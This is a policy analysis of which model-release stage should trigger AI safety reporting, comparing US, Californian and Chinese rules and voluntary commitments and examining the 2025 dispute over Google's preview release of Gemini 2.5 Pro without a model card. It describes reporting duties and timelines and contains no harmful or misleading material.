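# Which Release Event Should Trigger Safety Reporting for AI Models

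## Stages of a model release and how a reporting trigger works

Companies that build large AI models usually release a new model in stages. The developer's employees use it first, usually followed by outside testers, then perhaps some business customers, then the public. In some cases the developer finally posts the model's files for anyone to download. Since 2023, governments have attached safety-reporting duties to points in this sequence, and companies have made similar promises. At the chosen point, the developer has to disclose what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards it has put in place. Developers often publish this information in a report called a system card. Shorter reports are usually called model cards.

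Some rules start from training, and others from use inside the company, the first sale or public release. A duty's trigger is the event that starts it, together with the deadline and the exceptions. The choice of event matters because months can pass between one and the next, and people may use a model during that time before anyone outside the company has read anything about it. Many of the rules cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. American state laws define these as models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

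### From training to download

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A developer can keep the weights entirely to itself. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Gopher, a language model that the laboratory DeepMind announced but did not open to outsiders.

Once the model works, the developer can deploy it internally, which means using it inside the company for more than building and testing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, though that figure doesn't separate ordinary work from testing. A clearer example from the same study is TestGen-LLM, a code-writing tool that Meta used on Instagram and Facebook and kept in-house.

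Testing access lets outsiders evaluate a model or help develop it. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google said it had given early access to the model to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests models. In a limited release, selected outside users use the model for real work while the public has no access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in 2026.

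A preview is open to many or all users, but the developer labels it unfinished; "beta" and "experimental" mean much the same. Gemini 3 Pro came out as a preview on 18 November 2025, the day Fortune (2025) reported the launch. Developers also offer models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI first released GPT-3 through an API that only let users query the model. At general availability, the developer offers the model as a finished, supported product. Google Cloud lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as a stable model released on 19 May 2026.

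Finally, a developer can publish the weights. BigScience, a research community of more than 1,000 people, did so with its language model BLOOM and also released the system's other components.

Developers skip and merge stages. Gemini 3 Pro reached app users, API developers and business customers on the same day, while OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 began as a hosted product and became available through an API seven months later. The order of the stages is therefore only a rough guide, and they differ more reliably in who has access, for what purpose, and whether the developer can revoke it.

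The number of people with access to a model varies a good deal even before anyone outside the company has seen it. Stix and colleagues distinguish access for a whole company, possibly including contractors, from access for certain teams or a handful of executives. They add that some or all of the users may be other AI systems. A rule that refers only to "internal use" treats all of these cases alike.

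Testing access may differ from a limited release only in its purpose. Two firms can have identical accounts on the same server, but one probes the model for weaknesses while the other uses it to write code for paying customers. The difference lies in their contracts and in how they use the model, and outsiders can't easily see either.

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on where the weights are. A developer that hosts a model can switch it off. Google's *Gemini deprecations*, for example, describes a model after shutdown as "completely turned off". Downloaded weights stay wherever people have copied them. Restricting downloads to approved people doesn't help much, because those people share the weights. In 2022, Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with hosted access, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A report that arrives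 after the download stage can still inform users, but the developer can no longer recall the model.

### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

OpenAI ran the best-known early trial of a planned, staged release in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It had built the model in four sizes and worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. In February it published the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

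Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, write that the nine-month delay gave OpenAI time to study risks on the smaller models before deciding whether to release the larger ones, and gave everyone else time to adapt. They monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence about states and other well-resourced groups, whose activity they could not observe. OpenAI also could not prevent others from releasing a similar model during the delay. Students at two universities replicated the model on their own. One of them decided against publishing, but a group at Brown University released a similar model.

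GPT-2's staged release differed somewhat from a modern one. Each stage made a larger model available to the same public as a download, so OpenAI could not reverse any of them. A closer precedent for today's practice is the early access to the larger models that OpenAI gave four research institutions under contract. The standard agreement defined testing access by purpose, restricting partners to approved uses and barring them from using the model commercially or passing it on. It also required an update every four weeks. OpenAI kept control over what partners could publish, because they had to send in manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before submitting them to a publisher, and OpenAI could withhold approval on safety grounds.

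*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral board to decide who gets early access. It argued that without such a board, auditors might fear losing their access if they shared unflattering results. The recommendation is not law, but it ties a safety duty to a particular stage of release.

Solaiman's 2023 paper arranges the stages on a six-level scale, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. Toward the open end, outsiders can audit a system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over misuse. Similarly, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations, recommends that developers do more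 when the release is wider and the model is more capable.

The scale has two gaps as a basis for reporting rules. First, "staged release" describes movement along the scale over time, so a regulator can't use it to determine where a model stands today. Second, "fully closed" covers both a model sitting unused on a server and one that the whole staff works with every day. The second gap probably looked minor in 2023, but it has since become one of the main points of dispute about triggers.

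### Where the labels come from

Software vendors use the terms "beta", "preview" and "general availability" to tell buyers how stable a product is and how much support they can expect. In the 1950s, IBM ran an "A" test on a new product before announcing it and a "B" test before manufacturing it. "Beta" later came to mean a trial by customers.

Each vendor defines its own release stages and can change them. Google Cloud (2014) dropped its "limited preview" and "preview" phases as confusing and introduced Alpha and Beta instead. Google Cloud's *And then there were two* (2020) announced the end of Early Access, Alpha and Beta and the return of Preview. According to that announcement, a launch stage signals "production-worthiness, supportability, polish, and price", a list that does not include safety testing.

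Google's own use of "preview" varies too. Google Cloud tells customers that previews are for test environments unless it states otherwise, and that they come without service-level agreements (contractual promises about reliability). But in its list of Gemini models, Google allows production use of previews, and it typically charges for them. Even a generally available product may not be open to everyone. In September 2026, Google limited API access to its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, though some of these models had left preview long before.

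A preview can therefore have a far larger audience than a finished product. Google released Gemini 3 Pro "in preview" to everyone in an app with more than 650 million monthly users. According to the same announcement, 13 million developers had built with Google's generative models. The comparison is loose because the first figure covers all users of the app, not just those using Gemini 3 Pro, and each developer may serve many customers. Still, a finished model that Google sold only through its API would have started with far fewer direct users. If a reporting rule depends on the label, the developer chooses the reporting date, which is why the label mattered in the 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

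### The parts of a trigger and the duties it starts

A reporting trigger can be based on a technical event, such as the start of a training run above a certain size, or on a legal concept. The European Union uses "placing on the market", which means the first time a developer makes a model available on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. Legal concepts don't always match the stages of a model release. For example, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that only the developer's own staff use.

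A reporting deadline can fall before the event that triggers it, on the same day or afterward. As of January 2026, California's law allowed 15 days for incident reports and New York's allowed 72 hours, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

Some rules have exceptions. The AI Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Other rules have a testing exception, under which access for testing does not count as deployment.

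A trigger can start any of four duties, and they do not all suit the same moment:

- Publishing a report. California and New York require a transparency report when a company deploys a frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. Readers need the report to match the model they are using.
- Notifying a regulator. A notice can be short and confidential, so a developer can send it early without revealing much to competitors. Both states also require quarterly summaries about internal use.
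- Giving a government access for testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "release gate", at which government institutes would examine a model and regulators might eventually decide whether the developer could deploy it. Such a gate only works if the tests come before the release.
- Reporting an incident. Here the clock starts with something that goes wrong, on a date nobody has planned. The release stage matters only if the law limits the duty to models that a company has already deployed. Kwon and Casper read the European rules as covering serious incidents across a model's whole life.

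### Model M

In a hypothetical example, a company begins training Model M on day 0, in a run that will exceed 10^26 operations. Staff start using the model on day 60 and outside testers on day 90. Forty partner firms get access for their own work on day 120, a public preview opens on day 150, and general availability comes on day 210. The table shows how long each group has had the model when a reporting duty begins, for each event that could trigger the duty.

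| Event that starts the duty | Day | Staff use so far | Partner use so far | Public use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins | 0 | none | none | none |
| Staff use begins | 60 | none | none | none |
| Outside testing begins | 90 | 30 days | none | none |
| Partner access begins | 120 | 60 days | none | none |
| Public preview opens | 150 | 90 days | 30 days | none |
| General availability | 210 | 150 days | 90 days | 60 days |

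Deadlines and exceptions change these figures. If the rule names general availability and allows another 30 days, the report can appear on day 240, after 90 days of public use. If the rule instead names first access by any outsider and has no exception for testing, the duty begins on day 90, and the company must report before the testers have found anything. A testing exception moves the start to day 120, or to day 150 if the wording is loose enough for the company to count its 40 partners as testers.

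If the trigger comes too late, people are exposed to the model before they can read a safety report. If general availability is the trigger, M's public users go 60 days without a report. A model may also never reach general availability. Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* set 9 March 2026 as the end of API access to Gemini 3 Pro, 111 days after launch, and the replacement was another preview. A reporting duty tied to general availability would never have applied to Gemini 3 Pro. Google did refer readers to a model card on launch day, but such a rule would not have required it to.

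A report can also come too early, while the model is still going to change. On day 0, M's developer could offer only a forecast. By day 60 the developer has a model to describe, but the outside tests are a month away, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that it is standard practice to reassess a model after adding safeguards. The version staff use may also behave differently from the public one. Kwon and Casper point out that companies use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and that developers can retrain internal systems continuously, without the fixed versions that customers expect. A report from day 60 might therefore describe a model that the public never uses.

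Whether day 60 is too early depends on whom the report is meant to protect. It is probably too early for someone deciding whether to rely on the public preview. If the worry is what M might do inside the company, with access to its code and computers, exposure begins on day 60 and a report on day 150 comes 90 days late. A rule could require an early report and later updates, but it would have to define which changes require an update. As Kwon and Casper read the laws in January 2026, neither California nor New York had defined which changes require one between periodic reports, and the European rules left developers to judge whether a change was "material".

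## 2023 and 2024: rules that started from training, use or service to the public

By the end of 2024, officials in Washington, Sacramento and Beijing had written rules for large AI models, each with a different starting point. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 started from training and could require a report before training began. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed a month later, had one set of duties before training and another before the model's first real use. China's interim measures on generative AI, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023, apply once a company offers a service to the public. Under these rules, the first duty for Model M could fall anywhere from several months before day 0 to day 150.

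### Executive Order 14110 and planned training runs

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. The definition covered a model even if users only had access to a version with safeguards.

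The reports had to cover "any ongoing or planned activities" in training such models, who held the weights, and how the company protected the training and the weights against intruders. Companies also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government had written guidance for these tests, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and the model's ability to copy itself. None of these requirements depended on release, so a company that trained a model and never released it would have owed the same reports as one that sold access to it.

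The order set a default threshold, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own. It covered any model "that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The past tense fits badly with the rest of the section. On day 0, Model M's developer has an ongoing activity to report but doesn't yet have a model that "was trained". The two clauses are consistent only if the company counts the operations it expects to use.

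The department began by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a standing rule. The text in the Federal Register (2024) removed the problem with the tense. A company would have to notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.

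Suppose that M's training begins on 1 September. M's developer must first report the run in the notice due on 15 April (day −139), which covers plans up to 15 October. With other start dates, the first notice is due roughly three to six months before day 0, if the company has already planned the run by then. A company that decides on a run only a few weeks ahead might not have to file a notice until training is under way.

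The test results would arrive much later. Outside testers get M on day 90, after the answers to the October notice are due, around day 74. The next notice falls on 15 January, day 136, and if the bureau sends its questions at once, the answers are due around day 166, 16 days after the public preview opens. Although the rule had the earliest trigger of the three, the bureau could still have received the outside testers' findings after the launch, because the rule's quarterly schedule was not tied to release dates.

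The rule also left unclear what the developer would have to report once training had finished. By 15 April of the following year, M has been generally available for 16 days. If the developer has no other large run under way or planned, the operative text would let it simply affirm that it has no "applicable activities". But in explaining the rule, the bureau expected companies to report updates to what they had already sent. A final version would probably have had to resolve this conflict, since new safeguards and test results often come after the last large training run.

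In 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds for models and for large computing clusters, which had a separate reporting duty. The model threshold was meant for models that companies had not yet built, and the bureau noted that it was above all or virtually all models in use.

A training trigger suits a government that wants early warning. Officials would have known about M before it existed, and they would also have heard about models that no outsider would ever use. The public would have learned nothing, because the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to keep the answers confidential. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the rule as a way to assess defence-relevant capabilities, and the bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which concerns American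 industry's ability to supply the military. The reports were not intended for people deciding whether to use the preview.

Using training as the trigger left two other gaps. The rule covered American companies and anyone in the United States, so a foreign company that trained its model abroad would not have had to report, even if millions of Americans later used the model. The proposed text also counted operations per training run and had no rule for adding up several smaller runs on the same model. Its definition of training included fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model, but a fine-tuning run would have counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations on its own.

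Quarterly reporting under the rule never began. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents, lists the rule only as a proposal. On 20 January 2025, Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14148*, revoked Biden's order and dozens of others and told his advisers to review what agencies had done under them. A June 2026 order revived some of the same tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but left oversight of new models voluntary.

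### SB 1047: once before training, again before use

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, reused the figure of 10^26 operations and added a cost threshold. A model counted as "covered" if its training also cost more than $100 million at the market rate for cloud computing. We assume that M's did. The bill mainly addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. Its duties applied at different stages of M's life, as follows.

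| Event | Model M | What the developer would owe | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training is about to begin | Before day 0 | Cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety and security protocol | The public and the state's Attorney General, with redactions |
| First use beyond training or evaluation is about to begin | Before day 60 | An assessment of whether M could cause critical harm, a record of the tests, and safeguards | Nobody at this point; the developer keeps the record |
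| 30 days have passed since that first use | By day 90 | A statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior | The Attorney General |
| A safety incident comes to light | Within 72 hours | An incident report | The Attorney General |
| Each year, from 2026 | Annually | An independent audit | The public and the Attorney General, with redactions |

The developer's first duty therefore falls just before day 0. It includes a public plan that describes how the developer will test the model, which safeguards it intends to use and when it would shut the model down.

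Under the second trigger, the most carefully worded in the bill, the duties apply before the developer uses the model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, or makes it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". The only other exempt purpose is legal compliance. The earlier event sets the deadline, which for M is staff use on day 60. The partner access on day 120 and the public preview on day 150 trigger no new duties.

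Without the word "exclusively", a company could describe months of ordinary work as an extended trial. If an engineer at M's developer tries the model on real code and the code goes into a product, the trial has a second purpose and the exception no longer applies. The exception also covers only the training and evaluation of the same model. Using M to help build its successor would presumably count as use, although a company might well describe it as research.

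This wording was added in August 2024. The version before the California Legislature on 3 July imposed the duties "before using a covered model" and had no exception for testing. Read literally, it required the developer to finish assessing the model before running it, but a developer can't assess a model without running it. The August text fixed this problem and widened a separate ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The July ban covered commercial or public use, and it was arguable whether that included purely internal work. The final bill barred all use of such a model beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, including use by the company's own employees.

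The text of SB 1047 that passed would have required M's developer to complete risk assessments and safeguards by day 60, which is 60 days before any partner has access and 90 days before the public does. A later summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) leaves out that deadline and describes the bill as requiring both before developers released their models.

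The statement due on day 90 would have been based almost entirely on the developer's own tests, since outside testing begins that day. The developer could have left the outside testers' findings for the next annual statement. It also would not have needed to file a new first statement for a modified version of M if it had already filed one for the original and the changes were small enough to make the new version a "derivative". The developer could therefore have lightly retrained M between day 90 and the public launch without having to file anything more with the Attorney General until the following year.

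Under SB 1047, public users would have been able to read M's safety protocol from before day 0 and, eventually, an auditor's view of whether the company had followed the law. The bill required the developer to keep the test results and summarise its assessment for the Attorney General, but not to publish anything like a system card on the day the model came out. It covered the risks of a model inside the company well, but was weaker on what a customer might want to know on day 150.

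### What the veto objected to

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to the choice of models. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones or more so. He also complained that the bill did not take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

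He agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on much else. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that California needed safety protocols, with enforceable consequences for bad actors. He rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating such risks, though he wanted any rules to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

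Newsom's veto message does not object to requiring a protocol before training or an assessment before employees start using a model, so it would be wrong to cite the veto as a rejection of early reporting.

However, his complaint about the setting of use is hard to reconcile with a duty on day 0. Before training, M's developer can't know whether hospitals, banks or nobody will use the model, so a rule that depends on the setting has to start later. His message leaves open whether such a rule would replace the early duties or add to them. Earlier that month, he had told a technology conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. That worry could include the early duties, but he didn't single them out. SB 53, the narrower bill that followed in 2025, tied its main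 public report to deployment.

### China's interim measures and service to the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public within China. Companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. The definition of a provider includes anyone who offers such a service through an API.

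The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a first draft in April 2023 that did not exempt non-public use. The CAC added the exemption after a public consultation. The final text also repeatedly encourages research and wider industrial use, so the choice of trigger looks deliberate. The government wanted to control what the public could see without slowing down companies that were still building models or using them privately.

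The security assessment requirement also became narrower. The draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for an assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 17 of the final measures requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly those that could shape public debate or move people to act together. A chatbot that answers anyone's questions would clearly need an assessment. A public tool that removes noise from photographs might not, although it would still have to follow the other rules.

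The same services must file their algorithms with the CAC, under rules the regulator had already written for recommendation systems. The provider describes the service, its field of application and the type of algorithm, and adds its own assessment of the algorithm. The provider must update the filing within 10 days if the details change. The public can see the filing index, but most of the information goes to the state.

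Technical standards set out what an assessment should examine, including the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note on the later national version. CSET considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Such quick replacement would also make a one-off check at launch less useful, since the approved model may soon be out of date.

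### Ernie Bot before approval

The Chinese technology company Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in mid-March 2023, but most of the public couldn't use it. Baidu and its competitors, including Alibaba and ByteDance, put users on waiting lists or made them apply for access, according to *Chinese ChatGPT-alternatives receive government approval for widespread public access* (2023). The companies could announce a product and collect feedback from real users while they decided how many people to let in.

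On 30 August Baidu received permission to open Ernie Bot to everyone from the next day. Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023), which carried a Reuters report, called Baidu the first company to get such approval and mentioned earlier regulatory setbacks. TRT World's *China's Baidu rolls out its ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to public* (2023) reported that Baichuan and Zhipu AI received approval at about the same time. Baidu described Ernie Bot as "fully open to the general public". The restricted phase had lasted about five and a half months.

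This is weaker evidence about the interim measures than it first appears, because only the last 16 days of the restricted phase fell after the measures took effect. For most of that phase, Baidu was waiting while the CAC drafted and revised the rules, and observers at the time could only suspect that state limits explained the waiting lists. The case does show that Chinese companies treated full public access, but not invitation-only access, as requiring approval.

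The line between testing access and a service to the public is less certain. The article on scope in the Chinese rules sets no number of users at which a group becomes "the public". A waiting list that anyone can join and that the company clears within a week is hard to tell apart from a public launch. A list of a few hundred invited developers is much closer to testing access. A company might argue over the label "preview" under an American or European rule, but the label should matter little in China, because a preview that anyone can open is still a service to the public.

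While Baidu waited, the chatbot stayed behind a waiting list, but the company built Ernie into its search engine and other products that had their own users. Free Malaysia Today reported that this helped many of those products gain market share. If a rule depends only on whether a particular service is open to the public, the regulator has to check every product that contains the model, or it may miss the first one that is open.

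If M's developer offered the model in China, it would have no obligations for staff use on day 60 or outside testing on day 90. It would normally need its assessment and filing in place by the public preview on day 150, so it would have to start the work earlier, and a slow regulator could delay the launch. The deadline might also come 30 days earlier if one of the 40 partners used its access on day 120 to run a chatbot for the general public, because a service to the public would begin that day. The partner would be the obvious provider, but M's developer might also count as one because it supplies the model through an API.

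## 2023 to 2025: voluntary promises about public release and the dispute over previews

While officials in Washington, Sacramento and Beijing drafted their rules, the leading AI companies made three sets of voluntary commitments between July 2023 and May 2024. All three included public reporting on new models, but none set a deadline for it. The lack of a deadline led to a public dispute in March 2025, when Google opened its strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public without a safety report and explained that the release was "experimental".

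### The wording of the three commitments

In July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests of whether the model was fit to deploy. "Within scope" meant generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and any other model already released.

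The event is therefore public release, which for Model M would be the preview on day 150, since giving 40 partner firms access is not a public release. The document sets no due date for the report, but two passages suggest it should be out by release. The introduction describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and treats publishing the test results as part of that duty. The companies also acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limits of the systems they use, which is difficult if the report comes weeks after they start. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early analysis, listed principles for release decisions among the announcement's notable omissions.

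Three months later, the G7 governments issued the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Under its third action, developers should publish transparency reports "for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems" and keep them up to date. The code drops the word "public", so M's developer might owe a report on day 120, when the partner firms get access. The developer might also argue that a contract with 40 firms isn't a significant release. The code doesn't define "release", and its drafters chose that vaguer term for reporting even though they used "deployment" and "placement on the market" elsewhere.

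The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, lists 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. They promised to assess risks at several stages, "including before deploying" a model. In paragraph VII they promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. In paragraph VIII they agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in the assessments. The introduction repeats the promise to report capabilities and limitations publicly, but doesn't connect it to any release. The text sets a date only for a different document, a general safety framework that each company would publish by the next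 summit, in France.

| Commitments | Event that calls for a report | Deadline | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "Public release" of a significant new model | None | More powerful than any already released |
| G7, October 2023 | "Release" of a significant new system | None | The most advanced systems |
| Seoul, May 2024 | None, though risk assessment must come before deployment | None | As capable as the most advanced models, or more so |

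None of the three texts mentions previews, betas or experimental versions.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March to June 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. Anyone could use it for free from that day, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against rapid AI development. Within days, TIME later reported, everyone on Google's free tier could use the model, which meant hundreds of millions of people. The company wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Google published nothing about safety tests. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that the announcement did not contain the word "safety".

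On 4 April Google opened a paid "public preview" of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Until then, developers could send the model 25 requests a day through the free API. Paying customers could now send up to 2,000 a minute with no daily limit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025). The experimental version stayed free, according to Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

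The two versions seem to have been the same model. The software developer Simon Willison listed both identifiers on the day of the change, and each ended in "03-25". Google also explained, in a footnote to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), that the model it had previously called "Preview" would now appear as "Experimental (03-25)". The label, price, usage limits and data handling changed on 4 April (Google used data from the free tier to improve its products, but not data from the paid tier), but nothing suggests that the model became any safer or more finished that day.

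The first model card appeared on 16 April. It had six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, and included a short section on safety. A 17-page version with the results of specific tests followed on 28 April. Google then released new versions of the preview in May and June before making the model generally available.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since public access began |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental version opens | 0 |
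| 4 April | Paid public preview opens | 10 |
| 16 April | First model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Longer card with test results | 34 |
| 6 May | Second preview version | 42 |
| 9 May | Card updated to cover both versions | 45 |
| 5 June | Third preview version | 72 |
| 17 June | General availability | 84 |
| Second half of June | Technical report | 84 to 97 |
| 27 June | Last update of the model card | 94 |

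The first card was 12 days late if counted from the paid preview, but 62 days early if counted from general availability. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, wrote that the longer report came months after the "full version". That can't be right, because Google's card of 9 May still described general availability as a future event. The report came months after the experimental release.

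If the developer of Model M followed Google's timing, people using the preview from day 150 would get a short model card on day 172 and test results on day 184.

Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, has a policy for severe risks called the Frontier Safety Framework. It sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards, and lower alert thresholds that serve as early warnings. According to the card of 9 May, the March version had reached the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, but not the critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. People who defend computer networks would presumably have wanted this information in March.

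Google published documentation for the May version within three days, but had run fewer tests on it than on the March version. It repeated some of the cybersecurity tests, in which the May version solved 22 of 48 challenges and the March version solved 21. It relied on the March results for weapons, machine-learning research and deceptive behaviour, and said they made the new version unlikely to reach a critical level. That may well be reasonable for a modest update, but it also shows that a developer can meet a rule that only sets a deadline by publishing a report with little new testing.

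### Google's explanations

On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before release and that the missing safety report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. According to TIME, she said such releases were a limited way to collect feedback and improve a model before its production launch, when Google would publish a model card on the tests it had already run.

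This would make the production launch the trigger, which for M is day 210. The position is coherent if access really is limited. A few hundred testers who know they have an unfinished product can do without a public document, and any report on that version might soon be out of date. But hundreds of millions of people could open Gemini 2.5 Pro in an app, even though the free API had tight usage limits.

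Google soon abandoned that position, publishing the card of 16 April during the preview. By then its policy was to publish a model card first and a detailed technical report "once per model family", after the family became generally available. The card of 9 May repeats the policy on technical reports but doesn't give a deadline for publishing a model card after a preview opens.

When a card depends on a production launch, a model can be released and retired without one, as happened with Gemini 2.0 Pro. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's public list, has no card for it and says in a footnote that Google released it "as an experimental model only". Google retired it in April 2025 in favour of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did eventually publish some of the model's test results, as comparisons in its successor's card.

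Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card "meager". He offered two explanations for the delay, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Either Google hadn't finished its safety tests before the release, or it had a new policy of withholding the results until every user had the model. Google's statement of 2 April suggests that it had done some testing, since the spokesperson mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". In Google's model card, those are separate from the tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, which cover the most dangerous capabilities. The statement doesn't show whether Google had finished the Framework tests by 25 March.

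Bankston also worried about the phrase "once per model family". If Google reported only on the family, it might publish nothing on versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

### The British lawmakers' letter

The dispute resumed on 29 August 2025, when 60 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI UK, the campaign group that organised the letter, now lists 63 names on its page for *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025).

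The lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and paragraph VIII in particular. Journalists had asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model, and Google had not answered. The signatories also rejected the label: calling a model "experimental", they argued, does not remove a company's obligations when anyone on the internet can use it. They made three demands:

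- a definition of deployment under which "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed"
- a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models
- a statement, for each release, of which governments and outside groups tested the model, and when

Their definition would have settled the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and outsiders could easily check when a model meets it. But it would not cover earlier stages. M's developer could let its staff and 40 partners use the model for months, and deployment under this definition would still start on day 150.

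Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. It said that the AI Security Institute and other outside testers rigorously check its models, and had done so for Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the testers were the institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it had given the institute access only after 25 March. Neither TIME nor Nolan reported an answer to the demands for a definition and a timetable.

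### Whether Google broke its promises

The White House text gives little support to the defence that the release was "experimental". The promise covers only public releases of models beyond the current frontier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was released publicly, and Google had announced that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer made this argument within days of the release, citing Google's announcement.

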